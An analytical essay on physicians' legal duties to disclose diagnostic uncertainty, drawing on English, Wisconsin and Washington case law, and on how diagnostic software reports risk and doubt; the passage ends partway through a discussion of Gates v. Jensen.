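# Physicians' duties to disclose diagnostic uncertainty as a model for clinical AI

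## What diagnostic uncertainty is and where duties to disclose it come from

Diagnostic uncertainty means not knowing, or not being able to show, which condition explains a patient's symptoms. Doctors face it every day because many illnesses start with vague symptoms, tests are imperfect and treatment sometimes cannot wait. Courts, legislatures and professional bodies disagree about how much of this uncertainty doctors must disclose to patients. The same question now arises for software, much of it built with artificial intelligence (AI), that estimates how likely a disease is or suggests possible diagnoses.

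Anna, a hypothetical 52-year-old patient, sees her family doctor about pain on the left side of her chest that began the day after she moved house. It hurts more when the doctor presses on her ribs. The doctor thinks she has almost certainly strained a muscle, but a heart problem could cause the same pain, and no examination in the consulting room can rule one out. The doctor tells Anna that she has strained a muscle, recommends painkillers and sends her home.

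The conditions that could explain Anna's pain (a strained muscle, inflamed rib cartilage, angina, a heart attack) make up the differential diagnosis. The strained muscle is the working diagnosis, the one her doctor finds most likely or most in need of action. A condition can need urgent action without being the most likely one, so a doctor who only suspects meningitis gives antibiotics at once. When Anna's doctor settles on the strained muscle and acts on it, it becomes the final diagnosis, which may still be wrong. In *Differentiating Negligent Standards of Care in Diagnosis*, Liddell, Skopek and colleagues (2022) reserve the term "definitive diagnosis" for a condition that tests or treatment have established, and they note that doctors may never reach one.

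Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, reviewed 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found no definition in any of them. They proposed defining it as the clinician's subjective sense of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately. On that definition, a doctor who is wrongly sure has no uncertainty to disclose, so any complaint has to be that the doctor was careless to be so sure. The definition also fits software badly, since a program may not have a sense of anything. A definition meant to cover both doctors and software should therefore include "not being able to show". The review *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* also describes a rival usage, which counts only statements that convey doubt to a patient. By that measure, Anna's appointment contained no uncertainty, because her doctor had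 doubts but did not voice them.

### Forming, communicating and recording

Liddell and colleagues divide diagnosis, which lawyers tend to treat as a single act, into three: forming the diagnosis, communicating it to the patient and recording it in the file. Anna's doctor, for example, may have formed the diagnosis well but communicated it badly.

The doctor could have told her to call an ambulance if the pain spread to her arm or she became breathless. Telling a patient which changes in symptoms should bring them back, and how soon, is called safety-netting. A doctor can do it without mentioning the heart, but Liddell and colleagues caution that such indirect advice can fail because patients may not realise the doctor is trying to warn them. They imagine a woman with a chest infection who puts off a follow-up test because nobody has told her it is meant to rule out a tumour.

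A doctor can explain uncertainty clearly to a patient and still fail to record it. In another of their examples, a hospital doctor tells a man that he probably has costochondritis (inflammation where the ribs meet the breastbone) but might have angina (pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart). The doctor writes down only "costochondritis", as if the diagnosis were certain. The man forgets the warning, and his family doctor reads the file and prescribes pain relief. Two weeks later, the man has a heart attack.

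### Where the duties come from

Suppose Anna has a heart attack that night and survives with lasting damage. She could bring a misdiagnosis claim, alleging that her doctor reached the diagnosis without reasonable skill and care. Even if the diagnosis was competent, she could bring an informed-consent claim, alleging that the doctor didn't tell her something she needed to know to make a decision. She could also complain to the medical regulator that the doctor ignored professional guidance.

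English courts judge a misdiagnosis claim by the Bolam test. John Bolam sued after he was injured during electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital in 1954. Expert witnesses disagreed about the use of muscle relaxants and restraints, as the medical defence organisation MDDUS recounts in *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*. In 1957 the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. The case also concerned what doctors should tell patients about risks. Brooke (2015), in *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*, recalls the judge suggesting that the jury might not blame a doctor for playing down dangers he believed to be minimal when he saw the treatment as the patient's only hope. Brooke adds that a judge today would care far more about the patient's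 entitlement to know the risks.

Under the professional standard, a clinician must disclose what competent members of the profession would disclose. The English version is lenient because a doctor needs the support of only one responsible body of opinion, and a judge may not prefer one respectable body of opinion to another. A court can reject an opinion only in the rare case where it does not withstand logical analysis.

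Liddell and colleagues describe how an English court decides a misdiagnosis claim. The judge first decides, on the balance of probabilities, which signs were there to find and what the right diagnosis was. The judge then applies the Bolam test, asking whether a competent doctor could have missed those signs and whether one who noticed them could still have failed to reach the right diagnosis. If responsible doctors testify that they too would have diagnosed a strained muscle, Anna will probably lose. If she shows that a competent doctor would not have made the error, she must still prove that it caused her injury, by showing that a prompt diagnosis would have spared her some or all of the damage.

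The classic statement of the patient standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with back pain, had spinal surgery, fell from his hospital bed the next day and within hours could not move his legs. His surgeon put the risk of paralysis from such operations at about 1% but had not mentioned it because he thought it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. The court ordered a new trial and held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would likely find it significant in deciding on the treatment.

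The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and suspected that witnesses would present their own opinions as custom. They also thought that if the profession decides how much patients hear, it takes over part of their decision.

A patient who sues under *Canterbury* has to prove four things:

- the doctor did not disclose a material risk;
- the risk came about;
- it harmed the patient;
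- a prudent person in the patient's position, properly informed, would have declined the treatment.

The last item is causation. The court considered what a prudent person would have chosen, rather than relying on the patient's own testimony, because someone who has already been harmed can only guess, perhaps bitterly, at what they would have chosen. English courts consider what the actual patient would have chosen. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) describes an earlier case in which a woman who developed chronic pain after a hysterectomy lost partly because she would have had the operation anyway.

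The choice of standard also determines who has to testify. Under *Canterbury*, the patient needs medical experts to establish what the risks were and what caused the injury, but jurors can judge for themselves whether a reasonable patient would have cared about those risks. Under the professional standard, the patient also needs doctors willing to testify that staying silent was incompetent. *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* (Hall, 2024) reports that American states are split almost evenly between the two standards, with no clear trend. Hall is one of the drafters of the American Law Institute's summary of malpractice law. The draft requires doctors to answer a patient's relevant questions truthfully, even under the professional standard. Under that rule, a bare "no" would have been a breach if Anna had asked, "Could it be my heart?"

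Britain now uses both standards. In *Montgomery* (2015), the Supreme Court adopted the patient standard for the risks of a recommended treatment and extended it to anything the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient. The court later held in *McCulloch* that the Bolam test still governs which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to mention. In the court's example, a doctor who considers only four of ten possible treatments reasonable, and has responsible professional support for that view, need not tell the patient about the other six.

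Anna's case does not fit neatly into any of this, because *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* both concern harm from a treatment the doctor proposed, whereas her harm came from a disease her doctor did not mention. To show causation, she would have to prove more than a patient harmed by a treatment: that she, or a reasonable person, would have gone to hospital if told about the possible heart problem, that tests there would have found it, and that treatment would have come in time. Courts in Wisconsin, Washington State, Scotland and Singapore have disagreed on whether informed-consent law covers cases like hers at all. Liddell and colleagues accept that the professional standard governs forming a diagnosis, argue that the patient standard should govern communicating it, and leave open which should govern recording it.

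Professional guidance is less ambiguous. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, states in *Decision making and consent*, in effect since November 2020, that doctors who are uncertain about a diagnosis should explain this to the patient. A doctor can depart from that guidance without injuring anyone, so showing a departure doesn't require proving causation, the hard part of a lawsuit, but it also doesn't entitle the patient to compensation. Practice seems to lag behind the guidance. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reviewed sixteen studies and found that communication of this uncertainty is often limited. Where the professional standard applies, a common practice of not disclosing uncertainty helps a doctor who is sued for failing to disclose it. Guidance that changed the practice would in time change the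 legal duty.

### How software expresses doubt

Now give Anna's doctor a computer program. Software can express doubt in several ways, and one program may combine them.

Diagnostic software can express uncertainty as a probability or a category, and CoDE-ACS does both. The model, described in *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, combines a patient's details with blood levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, to give a score from 0 to 100 for the probability of a heart attack. It also sorts patients into low, intermediate and high probability groups. It placed 61% of patients in the low group when they arrived at hospital, compared with 27% using fixed troponin cut-offs. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* points out that troponin reflects injury to the heart muscle rather than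 a shortage of blood itself, so a low score would not rule out angina.

A symptom checker may give a ranked list, in effect a differential diagnosis. A chatbot is more likely to hedge in words, which can be hard to interpret. *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries* classified trauma clinicians' notes by how sure they sounded. It counted "possibly" and "rule out" as uncertain, but put "probably" and "likely" in the same class as a diagnosis with no qualifier. If Anna's doctor had told her that the pain was "probably muscular", that diagnosis would have been classified as certain.

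Finally, a tool can abstain, giving no result when its confidence or the quality of its input is too low.

A hypothetical tool that gives each of 1,000 patients with chest pain one of three figures for their risk of a heart attack illustrates how people measure such tools.

| Stated risk | Patients | Had a heart attack | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
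| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Suppose the hospital investigates everyone with a stated risk of 10% or more. The tool then flags 90 of the 100 patients with heart attacks, so its sensitivity is 90%. The 10 it misses are false negatives. Its specificity is the share of patients without a heart attack whom it leaves unflagged, which is 490 out of 900, or 54%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is 90 out of 500, or 18%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, which is 490 out of 500, or 98%. If the hospital raises the threshold to 50%, the same tool's specificity rises to 94% but its sensitivity falls to 50%, so 40 more people go home with a heart attack.

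Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. This tool is perfectly calibrated because 2% of the 2% group had heart attacks, as did 10% of the 10% group and 50% of the 50% group. But calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. A program that printed "10%" for all 1,000 patients would also be perfectly calibrated, yet it wouldn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

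### Average error and doubt about one patient

Anna's stated risk is 2%. The tool misses 10% of heart attacks, but her chance of being a missed case is not 10%, because most people in her group are not having a heart attack. A developer that discloses only the tool's sensitivity therefore does not give her doctor enough information to tell her her risk. The 2% figure is more useful, but it describes a group of 500 people, not Anna individually.

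Two doubts remain about Anna herself. One comes from chance, because even if 2% is the right figure, nobody can tell whether she is one of the two in a hundred. The other is whether 2% is the right figure for her.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how large the second doubt can be. They built models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous and ran them on the same 100 real patients. They varied the statistical method, the way of measuring and cleaning the data, and the hospital that supplied the training patients, which gave 594 combinations. They trained a model for each combination on each of 100 random samples, for 59,400 models in all. Average performance was high, and about the same as when they varied only the sample, but the estimates for individual patients varied widely. Even with 10,000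 training patients per model, the middle 95% of estimates for a patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one woman. At a common threshold for action, a 10% risk of cancer, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority.

More training data barely reduced disagreement between models built with different recipes. When the researchers held the recipe fixed and varied only the sample, going from 400 to 10,000 training patients cut the average range from 22 points to 4. When the recipes also varied, the share of models giving a conflicting result fell only from 12% to 11%. The large training sets were synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients, and a hospital does not pick its model at random from 594 recipes. The 39 points therefore show how much a patient's figure depends on choices that neither she nor her doctor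 sees, not how wrong any one model is. Barreñada and colleagues stress that good calibration would not reveal the problem, because calibration is also a property of groups. They still think such models are worth using, since a decision rule can benefit a population even if its figures for individuals are unreliable. They want doctors to take that unreliability into account when they discuss risks with patients.

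One partial remedy is to print a range beside the risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, complain that most models give a single figure. One exception they cite is a head-injury calculator that gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severide disability, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Intervals are wider for patients whose combination of characteristics was rare in the training data, so a single figure hides the most uncertainty for the patients the data represent worst. The width matters mainly when the risk is near a decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider at a 10% risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years. An interval from 30% to 95% is entirely above that threshold, so the uncertainty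 doesn't affect the decision, but an interval from 5% to 30% includes the threshold and leaves the decision unclear.

Riley and colleagues do not think that doctors should recite these intervals to every patient. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty that comes from which patients happened to be in the training sample, and this was the smaller part of the uncertainty in the ovarian cancer experiment. A range of 1% to 3% around Anna's 2% estimate could therefore be correctly calculated and still be far too narrow.

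Three parties could owe Anna a duty to disclose some of this. The developer builds the tool and knows its test results, including how well it performed on people like her. The deployer, which is the hospital, clinic or company that puts the tool into use, often chooses the threshold and can find out whether local patients resemble those in the training data. The clinician sees one number on a screen, but has also pressed on Anna's ribs and is the only one of the three in the room with her. If she had typed her symptoms into an app at home, there would have been no clinician, and only the developer or deployer could have told her about the uncertainty.

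## Wisconsin: a missed stroke, a duty to disclose, and the law that reversed it

From 1995 to 2013, a Wisconsin patient could win an informed-consent claim against a doctor who made a competent diagnosis but failed to mention a test that might have found something worse. Anna would need this kind of claim. The case of Thomas Jandre, a 48-year-old heavy-equipment operator, took the rule furthest and led the legislature to end it.

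On 13 June 2003, Jandre was on his way to a job site when the coffee he was drinking came out through his nose. He began to drool and slur his words, the left side of his face drooped, and for about twenty minutes he was dizzy and weak in the legs. His co-workers took him to the emergency room at St. Joseph's Hospital in West Bend. There, according to Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson (2012) in *Jandre v. Wisconsin Injured Patients & Families Compensation Fund*, Dr Therese Bullis examined him and made a differential diagnosis that included stroke, tumours, multiple sclerosis and Bell's palsy, an inflammation of the nerve that moves one side of the face. Most people recover from Bell's palsy within months. Doctors have no test for it and can diagnose it only by ruling out everything else.

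A CT scan came back normal, which ruled out a tumour and bleeding in the brain. But a CT scan does not detect an ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage, often in the carotid artery in the neck, cuts off the brain's blood supply. To check for a blockage, Bullis listened to Jandre's neck with a stethoscope for the whoosh of blood passing a narrowing. A severely blocked artery is as silent as a clear one, and at trial Bullis called listening for the sound a "very, very poor screening test". She did not order or mention a carotid ultrasound, a more reliable, non-invasive test that the hospital could have done.

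Bullis diagnosed Bell's palsy, prescribed medication for it and sent Jandre home with advice to see another doctor for follow-up. She did not tell him that his symptoms were unusual for Bell's palsy, that they also fitted a stroke or a "mini-stroke" (a temporary blockage that often precedes a full stroke), or that she had used a weak method to rule these out. Three days later, a family doctor thought the Bell's palsy was clearing up. On 24 June, eleven days after the emergency visit, Jandre had a major stroke that impaired his movement and thinking. An ultrasound then showed that his right carotid artery was 95% blocked.

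### Two claims about one ultrasound

Jandre and his wife brought claims for misdiagnosis and lack of informed consent. On the misdiagnosis claim, the judge told the jury to ask whether Bullis had used the skill and judgment of a reasonable emergency doctor, and added that she was free to choose among recognised methods of diagnosis. Two experts testified that they would have ordered the ultrasound, but others disagreed, and the jury found her not negligent.

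On the second claim, the judge told the jury to consider what a reasonable person in Jandre's position would want to know. The jury found that Bullis had withheld necessary information, that a reasonable person who had it would have taken the test, and that her failure to disclose it was a cause of his injuries. It awarded about $2 million. A patient in such a case needs to show causation, and the experts had testified that Jandre had a mini-stroke on 13 June, that an ultrasound would have revealed the blockage, and that surgery could then have made a full stroke less likely.

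Bullis's insurer appealed, asking the Wisconsin Supreme Court to rule that a doctor who has reached a competent final diagnosis need not mention tests for unrelated conditions. It complained that the Jandres were getting "two kicks" at a failed misdiagnosis claim. Abrahamson replied that the misdiagnosis claim is judged by the professional standard and the disclosure claim by the patient standard. The existence of several reasonable methods had protected Bullis on the misdiagnosis claim, because she could choose any of them, but it counted against her on the disclosure claim, because it meant there was an alternative to disclose.

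Justice Patience Roggensack, in dissent, thought the verdicts contradicted each other because both depended on the same ultrasound, and she would have ordered a new trial on the diagnosis. But failing to order a test and failing to mention it are different acts, and the jury could excuse the first and fault the second without believing inconsistent facts. Justice David Prosser, who voted with Abrahamson on the result, found it difficult to imagine a doctor explaining all this to a patient and then not recommending the ultrasound. His point is harder to answer. If he is right, a duty to mention the test is in practice close to a duty to order it, and the patient standard governs a decision that the law otherwise leaves to the professional standard.

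### How the duty grew

Wisconsin adopted the patient standard in *Scaria* (1975), drawing on *Canterbury*. A dye test to find the cause of Mr Scaria's high blood pressure had left him paraplegic. His injury, like Canterbury's, came from a procedure his doctors performed. A 1982 statute wrote the ruling into law, requiring doctors to tell patients about "all alternate, viable medical modes of treatment".

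In *Martin v. Richards* (1995), a jury found that a doctor had diagnosed his patient competently but disclosed too little, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that it could find both. Cheryl Martin, aged fourteen, had ridden her bicycle into the back of a truck. The emergency doctor diagnosed concussion, knew that she might also bleed inside the skull, and persuaded her father to leave her in hospital for observation. He did not mention that a CT scan could look for bleeding or that the hospital had no neurosurgeon. She did bleed, and she survived with severe paralysis. The chance of a bleed was only 1% to 3%, but the court held that this was not "extremely remote" when the consequences were so grave. It also held that what the doctor had to disclose depended on her condition rather than on his diagnosis of it.

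In *Bubb v. Brusky* (2009), an emergency doctor correctly diagnosed Richard Bubb's mini-stroke, warned him that a full stroke could follow, and sent him home to arrange a visit to a neurologist. Bubb had the stroke two days later. The court held unanimously that a jury should decide whether the doctor ought to have told him that he could stay in hospital for more tests.

*Jandre* went further than these cases, though Abrahamson presented it as a plain application of them. Martin's bleed could result from the head injury her doctor had diagnosed, and Bubb's stroke was a known sequel to his mini-stroke, whereas Bullis believed she had ruled out stroke. Abrahamson conceded that the court could have limited the earlier rulings to related conditions. She answered that it had not, and that a patient has the same interest in knowing about a danger whether it is related to the diagnosis or is one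 the doctor has excluded without being certain.

Roggensack read the precedents more narrowly, as concerning the risks of what a doctor recommends, such as staying in a hospital without a neurosurgeon. In her view, nothing Bullis recommended had injured Jandre. If the diagnosis of Bell's palsy had been right, she wrote, the recommended treatment carried no undisclosed risk. But Bullis had recommended that Jandre go home, as Bubb's doctor had, and Roggensack's argument leaves out the main risk of going home, which was that the diagnosis was wrong.

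### The limits, and a divided court

The statute did not require doctors to disclose technical detail that a patient probably would not understand, risks the patient already knew about, or extremely remote possibilities that might cause needless alarm. It also did not require disclosure in emergencies where failing to treat would do more harm than treating, or when the patient was unable to consent. Doctors did not have to know more than a reasonably qualified colleague in the same field, and were liable only for withholding information whose importance they recognised or should have recognised at the time.

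Abrahamson added that a doctor's duty to discuss stroke does not depend on whether the doctor lists it in a differential diagnosis. Bullis's list also included multiple sclerosis, and Abrahamson rejected the insurer's warning that Bullis would now have to explain every test for that too. The duty in Jandre's case arose from a combination of facts: symptoms that suggested a stroke, a grave and imminent danger, an uncertain method of ruling out stroke, and a better test that was readily available. If any of these had been different, she wrote, the jury might have found for Bullis.

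She meant this to reassure doctors, but it also shows why they worried. A doctor in an emergency room has to guess which combination a jury will later find sufficient. Ginsberg, a law professor who attacks the ruling in *Informed Consent and the Differential Diagnosis*, notes that lower back pain alone has about three dozen possible causes. Doctors who had to go through them all would see only a few patients a day. *Jandre* did not require that, but it also did not specify where doctors could stop. Stein (2015), in *"Error in Judgment" and Informed Consent*, supports disclosure, arguing that a doctor may choose freely between accepted tests but should still tell the patient about a more thorough one.

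Roggensack's most serious charge was that the ruling made doctors strictly liable, meaning liable for a missed diagnosis even without fault. She noted that nobody would have accused Bullis of withholding anything if Jandre had really had Bell's palsy. That is true, but negligence generally works this way, since a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone isn't sued either. Hindsight is the more plausible worry, because jurors who know that a stroke occurred will tend to think it was always likely. Abrahamson's counterexample was *Kuklinski* (1996), in which a jury cleared a doctor who had not mentioned a CT scan that might have prevented severe harm. The patient's first symptoms had not suggested a serious head injury.

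Two justices joined Abrahamson's opinion and two joined Roggensack's dissent. Prosser's vote decided the case for the Jandres, but he refused to join Abrahamson's reasoning, so it did not have a majority. He thought that earlier cases and the evidence supported the verdict, but he doubted that the patient standard suited cases in which nobody had done anything to the patient's body. He suggested that a committee including doctors should write clearer rules.

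### Act 111

On the day of the ruling, the state's medical society, hospital association and emergency physicians announced that they would seek legislation. In *Informed Consent Bill Clears Final Legislative Hurdle*, DuBeau, who had written those organisations' brief in *Jandre*, traces the resulting bill to a working group. Doctors who breached the disclosure statute risked professional discipline as well as lawsuits, because state law treated a breach as unprofessional conduct. In March 2013 the state medical board reprimanded the doctor in the case, according to Wisconsin Health News' *State board reprimands doctor who was found negligent by high court* (2013). The Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 139* (2013) passed the Assembly by 65 votes to 31 that May. The law took effect on 15 December, according to Karls-Ruplinger's *Duty of Physicians to Inform Patients* (2014).

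The Wisconsin Legislature's *2013 Wisconsin Act 111* replaced the patient standard with the professional standard, set by reasonable doctors in the same or a similar specialty. It also added an exemption for alternative treatments for "any condition the physician has not included in his or her diagnosis". Ginsberg is right that these are separate changes, because who judges a disclosure is a different question from what it has to cover. A state could keep the patient standard for the risks of surgery and still exempt discarded diagnoses, which is roughly the position Washington State's courts have reached.

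The exemption appears to defeat a claim like Jandre's, though its wording leaves some room for argument. The Act does not define "diagnosis", and Bullis's differential diagnosis did include stroke. Ginsberg and DuBeau both take the word to mean the final diagnosis, which fits the law's purpose. Even if the word also covered a differential diagnosis, Jandre would have needed to show that reasonable emergency doctors would have told him about the ultrasound. The exemption refers to treatments rather than tests, but the duty does too, so a patient who argued that a test is not a "treatment" would also be arguing that the duty does not cover tests.

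The wording was still in force in July 2026. The Wisconsin Supreme Court interpreted the amended statute in *Hubbard v. Neuman* (2025), but the dispute was over which doctors count as treating a patient.

Under the new exemption, a doctor who gives the diagnosis as "Bell's palsy, stroke not excluded" may have to disclose more than one who gives it as "Bell's palsy", even if both are equally unsure. Abrahamson had tried to prevent this by tying the duty to the patient's symptoms.

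The old law still governed earlier cases, including that of Ascaris Mayo, a 53-year-old woman who went to a Milwaukee emergency room with abdominal pain and a high fever. The doctor and physician's assistant who saw her considered infection as a possible diagnosis but did not tell her so or mention antibiotics. They advised her to see her gynaecologist about her fibroids. The next day another hospital found sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She fell into a coma and lost all four limbs. Moore, Matlock and colleagues (2018), in *Emergency Physicians*, report that the jury found that neither clinician's care was negligent but that both had failed to inform her, and awarded $25.3 million. Well over half of that was for pain, suffering and similar losses. In 2018 the state Supreme Court upheld Wisconsin's $750,000 cap on such damages, which sharply reduced the award.

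### Did the duty cause defensive medicine?

Prosser thought the patient standard was bound to encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to avoid lawsuits rather than to help patients. Abrahamson replied that a duty to mention reasonable tests does not give patients a right to unreasonable ones, and cited research in which better-informed patients often chose the least invasive and cheapest test.

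The objection is that the patient standard makes doctors more likely to lose in court, and that they respond by ordering needless tests. There is decent evidence for the first claim. *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) covers 714 jury verdicts in informed-consent cases from 25 states between 1985 and 2002. Patients won 27% of cases in states with the patient standard and 17% in states with the professional standard. In other malpractice cases the figures were 36% and 37%, so the gap does not simply reflect more generous juries. Still, patients lost nearly three-quarters of cases under the patient standard, which is hard to reconcile with anything close to strict liability.

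There is also little sign of a flood of claims in Wisconsin. A Wisconsin Law Journal editorial against the bill (2013) reported that requests for mediation, the preliminary step in a malpractice case, fell from 324 in 1995, the year of *Martin*, to 140 in 2012. Those figures cover all malpractice cases, so they don't isolate the effect of the disclosure rule. The Public News Service (2013) quoted Meg Gaines, a University of Wisconsin law professor, as saying that informed-consent cases were very rare in the state. Even the bill's author, Representative Jim Ott, conceded that it probably would not reduce malpractice cases, according to WPR's *New Bill, Aiming To Reduce Liability, Would Change What Doctors Tell Patients*. He hoped it might reduce defensive medicine.

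None of these figures measures how many tests doctors ordered, so the second step remains a conjecture. A fair check would compare how often emergency doctors in Wisconsin and in neighbouring states ordered scans before and after December 2013, and would separate useful scans from useless ones. For example, an ultrasound for a patient with Jandre's symptoms would add to the bill, but two experts would have ordered it for medical reasons alone.

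### A weakness the doctor knew about

For software, the most important fact in the case is that Bullis knew her method of ruling out a stroke was weak. She knew this only in general terms, and neither side at trial put a percentage on the risk. The developer of a diagnostic tool usually can give a percentage, because testing shows how many cases the tool missed.

The developer of the hypothetical chest-pain tool would know that, with the threshold set at 10%, it misses 10 of every 100 heart attacks and that patients below the threshold still have a 2% chance of having one. That is within the 1% to 3% range that the court in *Martin* refused to call extremely remote. Before Act 111, a Wisconsin jury could therefore have found that a doctor who relied on the tool to send Anna home should have told her about the remaining risk and about any readily available test that would reduce it. In *Johnson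 v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court also allowed evidence comparing different surgeons' success rates, if a reasonable patient would have considered the difference important. Evidence comparing a tool's miss rate with a blood test's would be similar.

But the statute puts the duty on the treating doctor. The Wisconsin Legislature's notes to it cite rulings that hospitals do not share the duty, and nothing in its wording extends it to a developer. So the developer that has the miss rate does not have to disclose it to Anna under this law, and the doctor who has the duty may never have seen the figure. Under *Kuklinski*, the doctor's liability depends on what the doctor knew or should have known, so if the developer doesn't share the miss rate, the doctor could avoid liability while the patient remains uninformed. Printing the rate beside the result would put the doctor in Bullis's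 position, aware of the weakness and able to mention it. Under Act 111, even that doctor probably would not have to mention it if the final diagnosis was a strained muscle.

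## Washington State: no duty to discuss a diagnosis the doctor has ruled out

Washington kept the patient standard but does not apply it to most missed diagnoses. If a doctor there considers a disease, dismisses it and never mentions it, the patient can sue for misdiagnosis but usually cannot bring an informed-consent claim. Washington's judges developed this rule largely on their own, whereas Wisconsin reached a similar result by statute after *Jandre*. Gordon McCloud (2022) stated the Washington rule most plainly in *Davies v. MultiCare Health System*.

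In August 2017, Mari Davies rolled her car. An ambulance took her to Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup with a headache, pain in her neck, chest and left shoulder, and tingling in her left arm. Dr Michael Hirsig ordered CT scans, which showed a fracture high in her neck. A neurosurgeon looked at the images and advised a collar rather than surgery. Hirsig had Davies walk around the room, found no neurological symptoms and sent her home with painkillers. The next day, in her family doctor's office, she showed signs of a stroke. She now has brain damage and lives in an assisted-living facility.

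The crash had torn one of the two vertebral arteries, which run up the neck. Clots form to heal such a tear, and a clot can travel to the brain. Doctors usually find these tears with a CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the arteries, but Hirsig did not order one. When he was asked in his deposition whether he had considered the injury, he answered, "Yeah. Absolutely." He had dismissed it because Davies had none of the signs he looked for, such as vertigo, blurred vision or loss of balance. Her experts testified that artery tears are common with neck fractures, that an angiogram is standard for a fracture like hers, and that aspirin or a similar drug would probably have prevented the stroke.

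A jury cleared Hirsig of negligence. The trial judge had already dismissed the informed-consent claim, the Court of Appeals revived it, and the Washington Supreme Court dismissed it again. Since 1976, a state statute has required patients making such claims to show that the doctor withheld a material fact "relating to the treatment". An angiogram finds a torn artery but does not treat it. Davies argued that Hirsig had correctly diagnosed the fracture and that the torn artery was one of its risks, much as a full stroke was a risk of Richard Bubb's mini-stroke in Wisconsin. Gordon McCloud answered that the tear was a separate condition that needed its own diagnosis, and noted that Davies herself had called the angiogram a diagnostic test.

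The statute is less clear-cut than that, because it counts nontreatment as a form of treatment, and going home without a drug to prevent clots carried a serious risk. Gordon McCloud also reasoned that Hirsig could not tell Davies about a condition he was unaware of. He didn't know that she had a torn artery, but he knew that she might, and a patient would want to hear about that possibility.

The practical argument for the rule is stronger. Henry, in *Washington’s high court considers new meaning for informed consent*, reports that the American Medical Association and several Washington medical groups asked the court to picture emergency doctors rapidly ruling conditions in and out for many patients at once. Explaining each dismissed possibility would take time from the patients who needed treatment. Henry's own example of a doctor having to raise meningitis with the parents of every child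 with an earache is less persuasive. Davies's experts had called artery tears common with her kind of injury, but meningitis is not common with earaches.

### A yeast result taken for a false alarm

The court's main precedent concerned a test result. Christina Anaya, a 32-year-old whose poorly controlled diabetes had weakened her immune system, went to hospital in August 2006 with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Four days later, a laboratory phoned her clinic to report yeast in her blood, a rare and dangerous finding. Dr Mark Sauerwein, who was covering for her usual doctor, consulted a colleague who had just treated her. They agreed that she should come in at once if she felt ill, and that the yeast was probably contamination if she felt better. She told a nurse she felt much better. Sauerwein brought her next appointment forward but did not tell her about the test result, which turned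 out to be correct. Two days later, the laboratory identified the strain but did not alert the clinic. Anaya died that November.

In *Anaya Gomez v. Sauerwein* (Johnson, 2014), the Washington Supreme Court held that a doctor who rules out a diagnosis based on the patient's whole clinical picture has no duty to discuss treatments for it. A jury had already found that the doctor, Sauerwein, was not negligent. Johnson, writing for the court, reasoned that a laboratory result is one of several tools for reaching a diagnosis and that some results are wrong. Sauerwein testified that he saw about one false positive a week. Johnson thought a duty to tell every patient about every result would be "unduly burdensome, pointless, and unwise".

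Anaya's widower argued that false positives for yeast in particular are almost unheard of. Johnson conceded that the expert testimony appeared to support this, but replied that yeast infections of the blood are so rare that none of the experts had seen one that began outside a hospital. That reply is fair, because the chance that a positive result is false depends on how rare the disease is as well as on how often the test errs. His other reply, that false positives in general are common, has little bearing on yeast.

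Justice González agreed only with the result. The one drug shown to work against Anaya's strain could damage her already weak kidneys, and doctors would not have given it before the laboratory identified the strain. The only expert who addressed the point said it was too late by then. González would therefore have rejected the claim on causation alone. He found nothing in the statute that prevents the same facts from supporting both a misdiagnosis claim and an informed-consent claim.

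González also rejected Johnson's statement that Sauerwein could have done nothing else, since Sauerwein could have repeated the blood culture. The appeals court's opinion in the same case, *Anaya Gomez v. Sauerwein* (Siddoway, 2012), records expert testimony that Sauerwein should have told Anaya about the yeast and sent her for a new culture. Other experts disagreed, but the trial judge had dismissed the consent claim without letting the jury decide it. The Supreme Court therefore had to read the evidence in the family's favour, and on that reading Anaya did have a choice to make.

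### The retreat from *Gates*

In 1979 Washington law was close to the opposite. That year the state Supreme Court decided *Gates v. Jensen*, a case about Elisabeth Gates, who saw a Seattle eye doctor about blurring and gaps in her vision. She was 54 and severely short-sighted, which doubled her risk of glaucoma, and her eye pressure was in the borderline range for the disease. The doctor examined her optic nerves without dilating her pupils, saw nothing wrong and blamed her contact lenses. When she asked about the pressure test, he said that he had checked for glaucoma and everything was all right. He could have dilated her pupils or tested her field of vision, both cheap and risk-free. She returned twelve times over two years before the clinic found the glaucoma, and she became functionally blind.

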